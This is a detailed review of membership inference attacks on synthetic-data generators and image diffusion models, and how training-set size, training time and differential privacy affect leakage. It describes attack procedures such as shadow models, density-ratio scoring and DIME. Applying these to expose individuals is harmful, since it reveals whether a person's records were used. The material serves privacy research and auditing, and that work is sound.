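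The attacker needs examples of matching and non-matching rows to learn from, but does not have the training table. Hu and colleagues solve this with a shadow model. The attacker trains a new GAN on the published synthetic table, as if that table were the real data, and generates a second table. The attacker knows exactly which rows in this second table match the new GAN's training data, and uses them to train a classifier that identifies matches from each row's contents and how often the row occurs. The attacker then applies the classifier to the published table. On the census data, the attack picked out 1,931 training records with 80% precision, meaning 80% of the rows it named were real matches.

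GAN-Leaks fails at this task. Every synthetic row is at distance zero from itself, so the nearest-sample distance is the same for matching and non-matching rows. Its score on the census data was 0.167, where guessing gives 0.169 and Hu and colleagues reached 0.668. (The score is precision averaged over all thresholds, and for guessing it equals the share of matching rows.)

Hu and colleagues trained GANs on different fractions of each dataset and found that their attack became more successful as the training set grew, especially up to half of the full dataset. They say this is because a larger training set contains more rows for synthetic rows to match, and because a GAN trained on more data learns the population better, which gives the attacker clearer patterns to use.

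The first reason would apply even to a generator that leaked nothing. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a particular combination of age, job and education. A training set of 100 people includes that combination about 10% of the time, and a training set of 10,000 almost always does. Anyone who knows the population can therefore infer that the combination occurs in the larger set without looking at any synthetic data, but they can't infer that a particular person with those attributes was in it. In the membership game, members and non-members come from the same population, so common combinations occur in both groups and the advantage disappears.

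Hu and colleagues tested whether their GANs had memorized the rows. For each dataset, they chose five records that appeared only once in the training table but unusually often in the synthetic output, then removed each in turn and retrained. The GANs still produced the removed records at about the same rate. Five records per dataset is a small sample, but the result suggests that the attack mostly finds rows the GAN would have produced anyway. This is compatible with the GAN-Leaks result, because more training data makes it harder to tell whether a given person took part and also makes the synthetic table resemble the real one more closely.

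One of their defences deletes every synthetic row that matches a training record, and another trains the GAN to avoid generating such rows. Platzer and Reutterer's warning about deleting matches applies to both.

### Differential privacy

A hospital with 1,000 patients cannot wait until it has 20,000. Differential privacy offers protection that does not depend on the size of the dataset. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

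P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller ε and δ give stronger protection.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the target and let D′ contain someone else instead. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

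true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can identify at most 0.27% of members. The same inequality also applies to the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "non-member", which limits the AUC to 0.73. Neither limit depends on the number of training records, so both hold for 64 patients as well as for a million, whatever else the attacker knows.

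The loss in quality depends on n, the number of records. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its patients who have diabetes. One patient can change this share by 1/n, so hiding that patient requires random noise proportional to 1/n. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard formula that sets the noise at about 9.7/n for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. That is about 10 percentage points for 100 patients, which makes the figure nearly useless, and about 0.1 points for 10,000.

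Training a neural network privately works on the same principle. At each step, the procedure calculates how each record in a batch would change the network, limits the size of each record's contribution, adds the contributions up and adds noise. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of records in the batch, so it distorts the total less when the batch is larger. A hospital with ten times as many patients can use batches ten times as large for the same ε. In a GAN, only the discriminator needs this procedure, because the generator never uses the real data directly.

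Chen and colleagues added noise while training PGGAN, using as much as they could without spoiling the faces, which was very little. With 1,024 training images, the noise lowered the AUC of the black-box attack from 0.95 to 0.89, and with 2,048 from 0.79 to 0.68. With 64 or 128 images, the AUC stayed at 1.00. Training took ten times as long as it did without the noise.

This training gave no meaningful differential privacy guarantee. Its ε was above 10¹⁰, so e^ε has more than four billion digits and the inequality above excludes nothing. The experiment shows that limiting each record's contribution and adding slight noise makes the attack somewhat harder. It doesn't show how a GAN with ε = 1 would perform on 1,024 faces, except that Chen and colleagues' generated faces would no longer have looked acceptable.

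Hu and colleagues used smaller values of ε on tables, and accuracy fell more on the smaller dataset. On the census data, with 31,655 records and ε of about 2, classifiers trained on the synthetic table lost about 1% of their accuracy. On a criminal-justice dataset with 3,694 records, the loss was about 5%, even at the much weaker privacy setting of ε ≈ 8. The datasets also differ in other ways, so size may not be the only cause.

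Lin and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, an ordinary GAN satisfies differential privacy without added noise, but with a δ roughly proportional to the number of published synthetic records divided by n, the number of training records. This guarantee is no stronger than that of publishing randomly chosen real records. A hospital that publishes one of its 1,000 patients' records at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but fully exposes that patient. A meaningful guarantee therefore requires δ to be far below 1/n.

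### What has followed

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images, and attacks on diffusion models also succeed when the training set is small. Work on protecting GANs has continued, though, and some of it affects how the older results should be interpreted.

Mukherjee and colleagues designed privGAN to prevent memorization without differential privacy. They split the training set into parts and train a separate generator and discriminator on each. They also train another network to identify which generator produced a synthetic record, and train the generators to make this identification harder. A generator that copied its own part of the data would be easier to identify, so the training pushes each generator toward patterns that all the parts share.

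To test privGAN, researchers trained models on 10% of each dataset. An attacker with access to the discriminator then labeled the 10% of records that the discriminator scored highest as training members. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the attacker was right 72% of the time against an ordinary GAN and 15% against privGAN at its strongest setting, which made the images visibly worse. Unlike differential privacy with a small ε, privGAN offers no guarantee against untested attacks.

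In the same tests, GANs trained with differential privacy at ε = 25 and ε = 100 resisted the discriminator attack about as well as the strongest privGAN. At ε = 25, the formal guarantee still allows an attack's true-positive rate to be 70 billion times its false-positive rate. Noise can therefore defeat known attacks at levels far too low to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

Sebag and colleagues found that the same ε can also allow different amounts of leakage in different models. They trained GANs and diffusion models with the same privacy procedure and budget, then attacked both with shadow models. The diffusion models consistently leaked more. The researchers attribute this to the way diffusion models learn to remove noise from real records. Training gives great weight to the steps where little noise is left, which amplifies the effect of any single record. In their analysis, the attacker's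 advantage is at most proportional to how much removing one record changes the model's loss, and that change shrinks roughly as 1/n. Real attacks therefore usually fall further short of the limit set by ε when the publisher has more data.

The low AUCs for large training sets may also reflect weak attackers. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that in some settings an attacker needs many more reference records than the model had training records to do as well as one who knows the population fully. Chen and colleagues' attacker used only one reference GAN, which raised the AUC for 4,096 check-in users from 0.50 to 0.65. An attacker with far more reference data might do better, so one simple attack's AUC of 0.51 for 20,000 faces does not establish how much the samples leak.

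## A tabular autoencoder: comparing the generator with the population

Most of the attacks on GANs used little or no information about the wider population. Van Breugel and colleagues designed DOMIAS, an attack for someone who has a published synthetic table and some reference data. They tested it mainly on TVAE, a variational autoencoder adapted to tables.

### A peak in the synthetic data may be real

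Attacks that use only synthetic records assume that the denser those records are around a target, the more likely the target is to be a member. Van Breugel and colleagues show the flaw in this assumption with a one-dimensional example, in which the generator's output has a small peak at x = 4. The generator may have overfitted to a training record there, or the population itself may have a peak there, just as a hospital that screens everyone at 65 has many patients of that age. The synthetic data would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of the population.

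An attack based on density alone also misses members in regions of the data with few people, just as the uncorrected GAN-Leaks attack could miss unusual pictures.

DOMIAS scores a target x by the density ratio p_G(x)/p_R(x), where p_G is the generator's density and p_R is the population's. If both are 0.10 at x = 4, the ratio is 1 and the peak is genuine. If the population's density there is only 0.05, the ratio is 2, because the generator produces such records twice as often as it should. The attack has four steps:

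1. Fit a density model to the reference data, to estimate p_R.
2. Fit another to the synthetic data, to estimate p_G.
3. Divide the second estimate by the first at each target record.
4. Name as members the targets whose ratio exceeds some cut-off, such as the median ratio.

### Changing the units does not change the ratio

The density of a single dataset depends on how its columns are expressed. Suppose the generator's density is 0.30 at x = 1 and 0.10 at x = 4. An attacker who relies on density alone would consider the first record more suspicious. If the publisher had recorded the logarithm of x instead, the density at each point would be x times as large, or 0.30 and 0.40, and the second record would be more suspicious, although the data contain the same information.

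Distances have the same problem. If one person has an income of $20,000 and their nearest synthetic record has $25,000, while another has $200,000 and their nearest has $220,000, the first person is closer to their record in dollars. The second is closer on a logarithmic scale, because 10% is a smaller difference than 25%.

The ratio avoids this, and the proof is short. Let y = g(x) be any smooth, reversible way of re-expressing the data. It stretches or squeezes the space around x by some factor J, which in one dimension is the slope of g. The same probability now covers J times as much space, so each density is divided by J:

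[p_G(x)/J] / [p_R(x)/J] = p_G(x)/p_R(x)

In the example, if the population's densities are 0.30 at x = 1 and 0.05 at x = 4, the ratios are 1 and 2 on either scale.

This proof applies to the true densities, but an attacker only has estimates. For instance, a kernel density estimate with one fixed width gives somewhat different ratios before and after taking logarithms. Estimates also tend to get worse as the number of columns grows.

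### Training-set size and training time

Van Breugel and colleagues ran their main test on the California Housing data, which has 20,640 records with eight numbers each. The records describe neighbourhoods, so no one's privacy was at stake. They trained TVAE on training sets of different sizes for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), generated 10,000 synthetic records, and gave the attacker 10,000 reference records. They ran each experiment eight times.

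The AUC of every attack was highest for the smallest training sets and fell to almost 0.5 for the largest. DOMIAS did better than the earlier attacks throughout. Since the attacker received 10,000 records, the largest training set cannot have had many more than 10,000.

A second experiment kept the training set at 500 records and varied the number of epochs. The AUC rose with longer training. Since the number of records was fixed, the extra leakage came from overfitting alone. A publisher with few records may therefore be able to reduce the leak by stopping training earlier.

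They also compared eight generators with the method from the hospital example, which copies real records and adds noise. Three of the eight (two GANs and PATE-GAN, a GAN with differential privacy) had a worse trade-off between data quality and leakage than the copying method. TVAE was among the generators with the best trade-offs. Another GAN, ADS-GAN, has an adjustable penalty for producing records too close to the training data. Raising the penalty at first improved both privacy and quality, because it reduced overfitting, but raising it further spoiled the data.

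### Where the attack's power comes from

Unlike earlier attacks, DOMIAS divides by the population's density and can use a neural network to estimate densities. Van Breugel and colleagues tested each change separately, with 500 training records. Dividing by the population's density produced by far the larger gain. The neural network helped further when there was plenty of data, but a simple kernel estimate was better when there was little. The choice of estimator mattered most for the reference data, because p_R is the denominator and a small error in a small denominator causes a large error in the ratio.

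Even rough knowledge of the population helps an attacker. In one test, the attacker had no reference records and knew only the average and standard deviation of one column, median income, but the attack still did better than it did without that knowledge. In another, the synthetic data described patients with diabetes, while the attacker's reference data also included patients without it. The attack got weaker as this mismatch grew, but the reference data still improved it when the mismatch was small or moderate. A publisher therefore can't rely on attackers' lack of a perfect reference dataset to protect the training data.

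The attacks also improved when the publisher released more synthetic records, since a larger sample gives a better estimate of p_G. This agrees with the hospital example, where publishing 500 records instead of 100 exposed almost every patient.

A second, private dataset on heart failure, with about 40,000 patients and 35 columns, shows how precise the attack can be. The table gives the share of members among the 20% of test records that each attack scored highest. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would give 50%.

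| Attack | Uses reference data | Members among the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| DOMIAS | yes | 86.2% |
| Distance to nearest synthetic record | no | 74.9% |
| Counting synthetic records within a radius | no | 74.2% |
| Classifier separating synthetic from reference records | yes | 72.6% |
| Nearest distance with reference correction | yes | 57.0% |
| Discriminator of a GAN trained on the synthetic data | no | 51.0% |

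Correcting the distance attack with reference data does not always help. The correction made the attack worse here, whereas it usually helped against Chen and colleagues' GANs.

DOMIAS's 86.2% means it found about 34% of the members and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the non-members as members. The insurer with 100,000 applicants would still make about 16 wrong accusations for every correct one.

### Small groups inside large datasets

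The heart-failure data contain a small cluster of patients who take angiotensin II receptor blockers, a type of blood-pressure medication. DOMIAS was significantly more successful against these patients than against the rest. Most of the other attacks made this group look safer than average, because they use high synthetic density as the sign of membership and the group lies where density is low.

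The hospital's copying generator helps explain why a small group is exposed. Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 40,000 patients have records far from everyone else's, but as spread out among themselves as the other records are. The other 39,800 patients add almost nothing to the density near a member of this group, so only the other 199 members can hide that patient. The factor 1/n in the trace becomes 1/200, whatever the total number of patients. With ten measurements and a noise width of 0.5, a typical patient's trace is about 4 in the large group and about 850 in the small one.

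Leakage therefore depends on the number of similar records, and adding thousands of dissimilar ones does not reduce it. An overall AUC would hide the problem, as it did with the 50 copied patients, because the 200 are only 0.5% of the members.

The heart-failure experiment is weaker evidence for this than its 40,000 records suggest. Van Breugel and colleagues do not state the training-set size for this test, but their appendix says they calculated the group results from earlier runs, which used 500 training records. The experiment therefore shows a small group leaking inside a small training set. The reasoning about similar records implies that a small group would also leak inside a large training set, but the experiment did not test this directly.

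*SoK* (2026) finds a similar pattern in reconstruction attacks, which use a synthetic table to fill in missing values in a real person's record. Against TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, the attacks scored 8.4% on American Indian and Alaska Native people, who made up 1.1% of the data, and 1.2% on the white majority. With a differentially private generator, every group's score stayed within 1.5 times the average.

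Checking each group separately is difficult. According to *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (2026), earlier studies found that the most exposed group varies by generator, and that differences in risk are hard to estimate when groups are small. The paper also reports that a pass/fail privacy test rejected clean data when applied group by group.

### Measuring the influence of one record

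A high density ratio at a target's record shows that the generator produces too many records there, but the cause might be another member with a similar record. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) therefore criticises DOMIAS for testing the wrong hypothesis. Its attack, Gen-LRA, measures how much better the reference data explain the synthetic data when the target is added to the reference data.

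The attacker fits one kernel density estimate to the m reference records and another to the same records plus the target x. At each of the ten synthetic records nearest to x, the attacker computes the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first. The score is the sum of these logarithms, and a positive score suggests membership.

The score has a simple approximate formula. Adding x changes the estimated density at a synthetic record s from p_R(s) to [m·p_R(s) + K(s − x)]/(m + 1), where K(s − x) is the height at s of the bump centred on x. Dividing by p_R(s), and using the fact that the logarithm of a number close to 1 is roughly its difference from 1, gives

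score ≈ 1/(m + 1) × the sum over the ten records of [K(s − x)/p_R(s) − 1]

A synthetic record adds a lot to the Gen-LRA score if it is close to the target and in a place where the reference data are sparse. DOMIAS calculates one ratio, at the target, while Gen-LRA adds up similar ratios at ten nearby synthetic records. The criticism of DOMIAS still partly applies to Gen-LRA, because a synthetic copy of another member close to the target also raises the target's score.

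Ward, Wang and Cheng also proved that, if a fixed share of the synthetic records are noisy copies of training records, the gap between the average member's score and the average non-member's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as the trace in the hospital example. The proof assumes that the generator copies all training records equally, but they acknowledge that real generators usually memorize rare records more strongly.

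They then simulated this kind of generator with 500 members, 40 columns and 500 synthetic records, half of them noisy copies of members. When the noise was small, DOMIAS, Gen-LRA with a single neighbour and the nearest-distance attack all reached an AUC of about 0.69 and identified about 40% of members without a false positive. Both figures follow from how many members were copied. About 250 copies of randomly chosen members leave 61% uncopied, so 39% can be found. The AUC, calculated as for the 50 copied patients, is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.70. With moderate noise, DOMIAS and the distance attack collapsed, but Gen-LRA with ten neighbours still worked because it combined weak evidence from several records. With a lot of noise, every attack failed.

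The main benchmark covered 35 datasets and nine generators, with 1,525 synthetic datasets in all. Each generator trained on 80% of a dataset. The last two columns of the table are averages over the 100 runs with the most leakage by each measure.

| Attack | Runs with the highest AUC | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-LRA | 38.6% | 0.589 | 5.3% |
| Classifier | 16.0% | 0.557 | 2.1% |
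| Nearest distance, reference-corrected | 12.0% | 0.570 | 4.4% |
| DOMIAS | 10.0% | 0.546 | 2.4% |
| Nearest distance | 9.0% | 0.579 | 4.0% |

Gen-LRA won far more often than any other attack, but its margins were small. Even in the worst 100 runs, its average AUC was only 0.01 above that of the simplest distance attack. Much of the leakage came from RealTabFormer, a generator based on a language model that often produces near-exact copies. It accounted for 42 of the 100 runs with the highest AUC. PATE-GAN with ε = 1 leaked least and produced the worst data.

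In a smaller experiment, the researchers cut the training sets to 250 records to make the generators overfit more. Gen-LRA's AUC then exceeded 0.65 on the leakiest generators. When they replaced the kernel estimate with the type of neural network that van Breugel and colleagues had used, the AUC never got much above 0.56. Two neural networks trained on almost the same data differ by chance, and these differences can hide the effect of adding one record.

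The form of the data also affected the results, although Gen-LRA's ideal score, like the density ratio, provably does not depend on it. The average AUC over the 100 best runs was 0.616 when categories were simply numbered, 0.594 when a neural network compressed the tables first, and 0.575 with a standard statistical compression.

### Combining attacks

Ward and colleagues' benchmark of 57 datasets ranked the attacks quite differently, and no attack came first in more than 16.2% of runs. By average rank on AUC, DPI came first of the eight single attacks and Gen-LRA fifth. DPI counts how many of a target's nearest neighbours are synthetic and how many are reference records. The two benchmarks share several researchers but use different datasets and partly different generators, which may explain the disagreement. A publisher therefore cannot assume that the top-ranked attack in a benchmark is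 the strongest for a new dataset.

The attacks also often give different answers for individual records. On the output of TabSyn, another diffusion model for tables, many pairs of attacks differed on 20% to 40% of records. This suggests that the attacks detect different traces of the training data, so Ward and colleagues tried combining them. One method averages the eight scores, another gives more weight to attacks that had more often performed best, and a third takes a majority vote.

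| Strategy | Average rank among 11, by AUC |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 3.7 |
| Majority vote | 3.7 |
| Simple average | 4.3 |
| DPI, the best single attack | 5.5 |
| DOMIAS | 6.0 |
| Gen-LRA | 6.5 |

The weighted average had an unfair advantage because its weights came from results on the same benchmark, but the majority vote did equally well without weights. No combination was often the best on a particular dataset, but combinations were rarely bad, which matters to an attacker who can't check whether their guesses are right. A randomly chosen combination had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack on 90.6% of the synthetic datasets. Adding attacks beyond about 11 didn't help, because the extra ones were mostly the same attacks with different settings.

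Some attacks were also more useful in combination than alone. Removing the nearest-distance attack lowered the combined AUC more than removing DPI did. Publishers who want to run many attacks can use *Synth-MIA* (2025), an open-source package that includes 13.

### Testing a generator uses up training data

All of these tests need real records that the generator did not train on, and a publisher with few records has none to spare. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) point out in *ReMIA* that one of van Breugel and colleagues' experiments used 11,000 records to test a generator trained on 500. Shadow-model attacks need even more, and one study used 75,000 records to test generators trained on 1,000. No one had directly compared DOMIAS with shadow-model attacks, which Scassola and colleagues regard as the strongest.

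If a hospital with 11,000 patients tests a generator trained on only 500 of them and then trains the final version on all 11,000, the test will probably overstate how much the final version leaks.

Scassola and colleagues, who work for the synthetic-data company Aindo, propose a test that needs fewer spare records. With 11,000 patients, the hospital could build two training sets of 10,000 that share 9,000 patients. It would train the generator on each, then train a classifier to tell the two synthetic tables apart. It would then use the classifier to predict which training set each of the 2,000 unshared patients belonged to. If the predictions are better than chance, the synthetic tables contain information about individual patients. In their experiments, the score tracked the success of the strongest attacks. An outsider could not run this test, because they would not have two synthetic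 tables from overlapping training sets.

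## Diffusion models: more data delays copying

Van Breugel and colleagues found that TVAE leaked more the longer it trained on the same 500 records. Diffusion models, which generate most AI pictures today, can also start copying their training images if trained long enough. Researchers have found that doubling the number of training images roughly doubles the time before copying starts. Membership starts to leak earlier, so a model that has never produced a copy may still reveal which images it was trained on.

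### Learning to remove noise

Each training step adds random noise to a batch of training images and has a neural network predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. The amount of noise varies from barely visible to enough to hide almost the whole image. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this until the image is clean.

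In *DIME*, Do and Alabi (2026) worked out what the network would predict if it minimised the loss perfectly on n training images. Any of the n images could have produced a given noisy picture, some more plausibly than others, so the best guess at the original is a weighted average of all n. Apart from a scaling factor, each image's weight is proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the noisy picture and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

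Suppose D² is 100 for one training image and 120 for another. The nearer image gets about 1.5 times the weight when σ is 5 and about 22,000 times the weight when σ is 1. As the noise shrinks, the average approaches the nearest training image, and the last steps of generation pull the picture onto it.

A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore only copy its training images, like the hospital's generator with the noise width set to zero, whether it had 100 images or 100,000. Real models produce new pictures only because their training does not reach a perfect fit.

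### Copying starts later when n is larger

Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The main network had 4 million parameters (adjustable numbers). At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 faces, counted the copies, and measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

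A generated face counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For example, a face at distances 2 and 10 from its two nearest training images is a copy, while a face at distances 4 and 5 is not. Raw distances shrink as n grows, but a ratio avoids this problem because both distances shrink together. The rule misses copies of a picture that occurs twice in the training set, because the two nearest distances are then equal.

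Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. The share of generated images that were copies stayed at zero until about 300 steps per training image and then rose. A model trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its outputs were copies at 1.62 million steps.

Between these two times, the model draws good faces without copying. This interval gets longer as n grows. The two times coincide at roughly 330 faces, and with fewer, this network starts copying before it draws well. With 128 faces, for example, copying would start after about 38,000 steps, long before the pictures are good.

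If a training set is so large that the network has too few parameters to store the images' details, the network never starts copying, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues' longest run, on 32,768 faces, was consistent with approaching this limit, since after 11 million steps the loss on new faces was still close to the loss on training faces.

### Why the delay is proportional to n

Bonnaire and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that neural networks learn smooth patterns before sharp, local ones. The perfect prediction for n training images has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces from the population, and a sharp part, which pulls generated pictures toward the particular training images. The network learns the smooth part first and can then generate convincing new faces, but if training continues, it also learns the sharp part.

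Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, explain why the second stage takes n times longer. At low noise levels, the pull toward one training image matters only in a small region around that image. Only one training example in n falls in that region, so the region contributes 1/n of the loss and the pressure to learn it is 1/n as strong. Every training image contributes to the smooth part, so the pressure to learn that part is not weakened in this way. They proved the result for kernel regression, a simplified form of learning that approximates some very wide networks. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same scaling for a network in which only the last layer learns.

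Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later with more training images even when each image is used equally often. They had used batches of up to 512 images, so each image in a larger set came up less often, which could have explained the delay. To test this, they trained on 128 to 512 faces and used every face at every step. The step at which copying started still grew in proportion to the number of faces. This control covers only small sets of faces, although they found the same pattern with up to 4,096 records of simple artificial data.

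Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found a result that is hard to reconcile with this. When they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with batches of 16 to 128 images, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before the model began to overfit. The onset therefore depended on the total number of images processed, as the repetition explanation predicts. But Favero and colleagues found that the onset in a small network with one hidden layer hardly changed between small batches and the full training set. The experiments used different networks, batch sizes and training methods, and the role of repetition remains unsettled.

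All three groups agree that, at a fixed batch size, a model trained on ten times as much data starts copying after ten times as many steps. But a publisher who keeps the number of epochs the same also trains for ten times as many steps, so the extra data give no protection. The benefit comes from keeping the number of steps fixed, which barely lowers quality because the time needed to produce good pictures does not depend on n.

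### Larger networks and other kinds of data

Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width, giving it 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both the time until good pictures appeared and the time until copying started, so the number of images at which the two times coincide stayed about the same. Marion and Wu tested networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. The larger ones also overfitted sooner, and their best pictures were better.

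Favero and colleagues found the linear relationship in a network of about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. After 262,144 steps, 1% of the images generated by the model with the most training data were copies, while the models with the least data produced only copies. The training time before copying began was also proportional to n in a diffusion model that generates text, trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages. They found the same in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, when they trained it further on a small set of pictures.

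They also tested whether a model always learns something general before it starts to copy. They trained models on strings of symbols built from a hierarchy of made-up rules, so a program could check whether a generated string was valid. Learning all the rules took about 4,096 examples. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced valid new strings well before it copied any, while one trained on 256 produced valid strings only when it started copying. Longer training does not help the smaller model, because 256 strings are too few to determine the rules.

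The figure of 300 steps per image is specific to Bonnaire and colleagues' setup, so a publisher can't use it as a safety limit for another model. The team trained with plain stochastic gradient descent to make the timing easy to analyse. In their tests on artificial data, both stages arrived after far fewer steps with Adam, the method most developers use.

### Membership leaks before copies appear

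Bonnaire and colleagues measured the loss on the training faces and on 2,048 held-out faces. The two losses were almost identical at first, but later the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. This split also came at a time proportional to n, and always before the first copies.

A model can have a lower loss on a training face without being able to reproduce it. A slight pull toward the face is enough to improve the model's noise predictions for it, but the pull has to be much stronger before the model generates that face from random noise.

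The lag matters for privacy because an attacker can use the loss directly. Yeom and colleagues proved that any gap in average loss lets such an attacker do better than chance. Between the split and the first copies, a publisher could search thousands of generated pictures, find no copies and conclude that the model is safe, even though an attacker with the model can already tell members from non-members.

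The usual quality measures don't reveal the problem either. Marion and Wu computed FID against both the training images and fresh ones, and found little or no difference throughout training, even as the output changed from new images to copies. The two sets come from the same population, so their statistics are similar.

The split is a better warning than the first copy, and the model seems to contain little information about individuals before the split. Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and started both from the same random noise. Before the split, the two models generated nearly identical faces, although they shared no training images. Afterwards, each model's faces became more like those in its own training set.

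Stopping training at the split worked well with 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. The model reached its best FID at about that point and produced no copies. With 2,048 faces, the generated pictures were not yet fully coherent at the split. Finding the split also requires a holdout set.

Favero and colleagues, like Marion and Wu, use "memorization time" for the moment when the losses diverge, while Bonnaire and colleagues use it for the moment when copies appear. A model whose training stopped before Bonnaire and colleagues' memorization time may therefore already leak membership.

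### Attack success by training-set size

*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (Hu and Pang, 2023) uses the loss directly to infer membership. The attacker, who has access to the model, adds a chosen amount of noise to the target picture and measures the error in the network's prediction. A small error suggests that the picture was in the training set. Hu and Pang trained the same type of model on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 faces from FFHQ, a collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr.

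| Training faces | Members found at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | more than 65% |
| 30,000 | about 15% |

Guessing would find 10%. With 1,000 faces, the attack also identified every member without a single false positive.

Every model trained for 500,000 steps, or 500 steps per image for the smallest set and about 17 for the largest. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of more data at a fixed number of steps. A longer run on 30,000 faces would probably have leaked more.

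The attack works best with a moderate amount of noise. Diffusion models of this type use 1,000 noise levels. At level 600, a person can no longer recognise the face, but the attack on the model trained on 1,000 faces was still correct 81% of the time. At level 800, its accuracy was 53%, close to chance.

For their main attacks, Hu and Pang selected the version of each model with the best FID, calculated against the training images. A model that copies its training set scores well on that measure, so this choice can favour the versions that leak most.

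Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, compared a diffusion model with a GAN. They adjusted the number of epochs so that every model processed the same total number of images, regardless of training set size. The table gives the AUC for CelebA faces. An attacker with access to the model uses the diffusion model's loss or the GAN's discriminator. An attacker with only generated samples uses Chen and colleagues' nearest-sample attack.

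| n | Diffusion, with model | GAN, with discriminator | Diffusion, samples only | GAN, samples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 12,000 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The diffusion model leaked more than the GAN when trained on 600 or 6,000 faces and slightly less when trained on 12,000. On CIFAR-10, the GAN already leaked more at 6,000 images (0.98 against 0.80), but its pictures were so poor that Matsumoto and colleagues based their conclusions on the faces.

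In the row for 6,000 faces, an attacker with the diffusion model found 65% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while an attacker with 12,000 generated pictures did no better than guessing.

The comparison also understates the difference for a publisher who wants to share a trained model. The owner of a GAN can delete the discriminator first, but a diffusion model has only one network, which is trained directly on the real records and is needed to generate pictures. Sharing the model therefore always lets an attacker compute the loss.

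When a publisher releases only pictures, the number of denoising steps used to generate them also affects the leak. With 600 training faces, Matsumoto and colleagues' samples-only attack had an AUC of 0.54 with 10 steps and 0.97 with 50. The 50-step pictures were also far better, with an FID of 12 instead of 101.

### DIME and the spread of nearby training images

Earlier attacks on diffusion models relied mostly on one signal, the size of the network's error or of its predicted noise. Do and Alabi (August 2026) used their formula for the perfect network to find a second signal.

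Suppose an attacker gives a perfect network the target picture with almost no noise added. If the target is a member, nearly all the weight falls on the target, and the network's guess at the original is correct. If it is an isolated non-member, the weight falls on some other training image, and the guess is visibly wrong. Earlier attacks detect this difference. But they can misclassify a non-member surrounded by several training images, because the average of those images may lie very close to the target.

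The simplest example has two training records, −1 and 1, and a target at 0. Each record gets half the weight, so the average is exactly 0 and the guess looks perfect, although 0 was not in the training set. The spread of the records around their average gives the target away. Do and Alabi combine both signals in one quantity, the expected squared distance from the target to a training record drawn according to the weights:

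expected squared distance = (distance from the target to the weighted average)² + spread of the training records around that average

For the target at 0 this is 0² + 1 = 1. For an isolated member it is close to 0.

The attacker cannot see the weights but can estimate both terms from the network's predictions. The size of the predicted noise gives the first term. For the second, the attacker changes the picture slightly in random directions and measures how much the prediction changes. Two queries are enough for a rough estimate, and the results in the table below are based on 11. The table compares DIME with an attack that uses only the loss.

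| Training images | n | AUC, loss | AUC, DIME | Members found at 1% false positives, loss | Members found at 1% false positives, DIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 1,000 | 0.754 | 0.869 | 10% | 22% |
| STL10-U photographs | 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 52% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25,000 | 0.844 | 0.934 | 7% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 25,000 | 0.825 | 0.918 | 9% | 27% |
| CelebA faces | 30,000 | 0.735 | 0.846 | 6% | 14% |
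| ImageNet photographs | about 1.3 million | 0.806 | 0.926 | 2% | 15% |

DIME's gains are largest at the low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier attack had an AUC of 0.92, only slightly below DIME's, but it found about 16% of members at that rate, compared with 47% for DIME.

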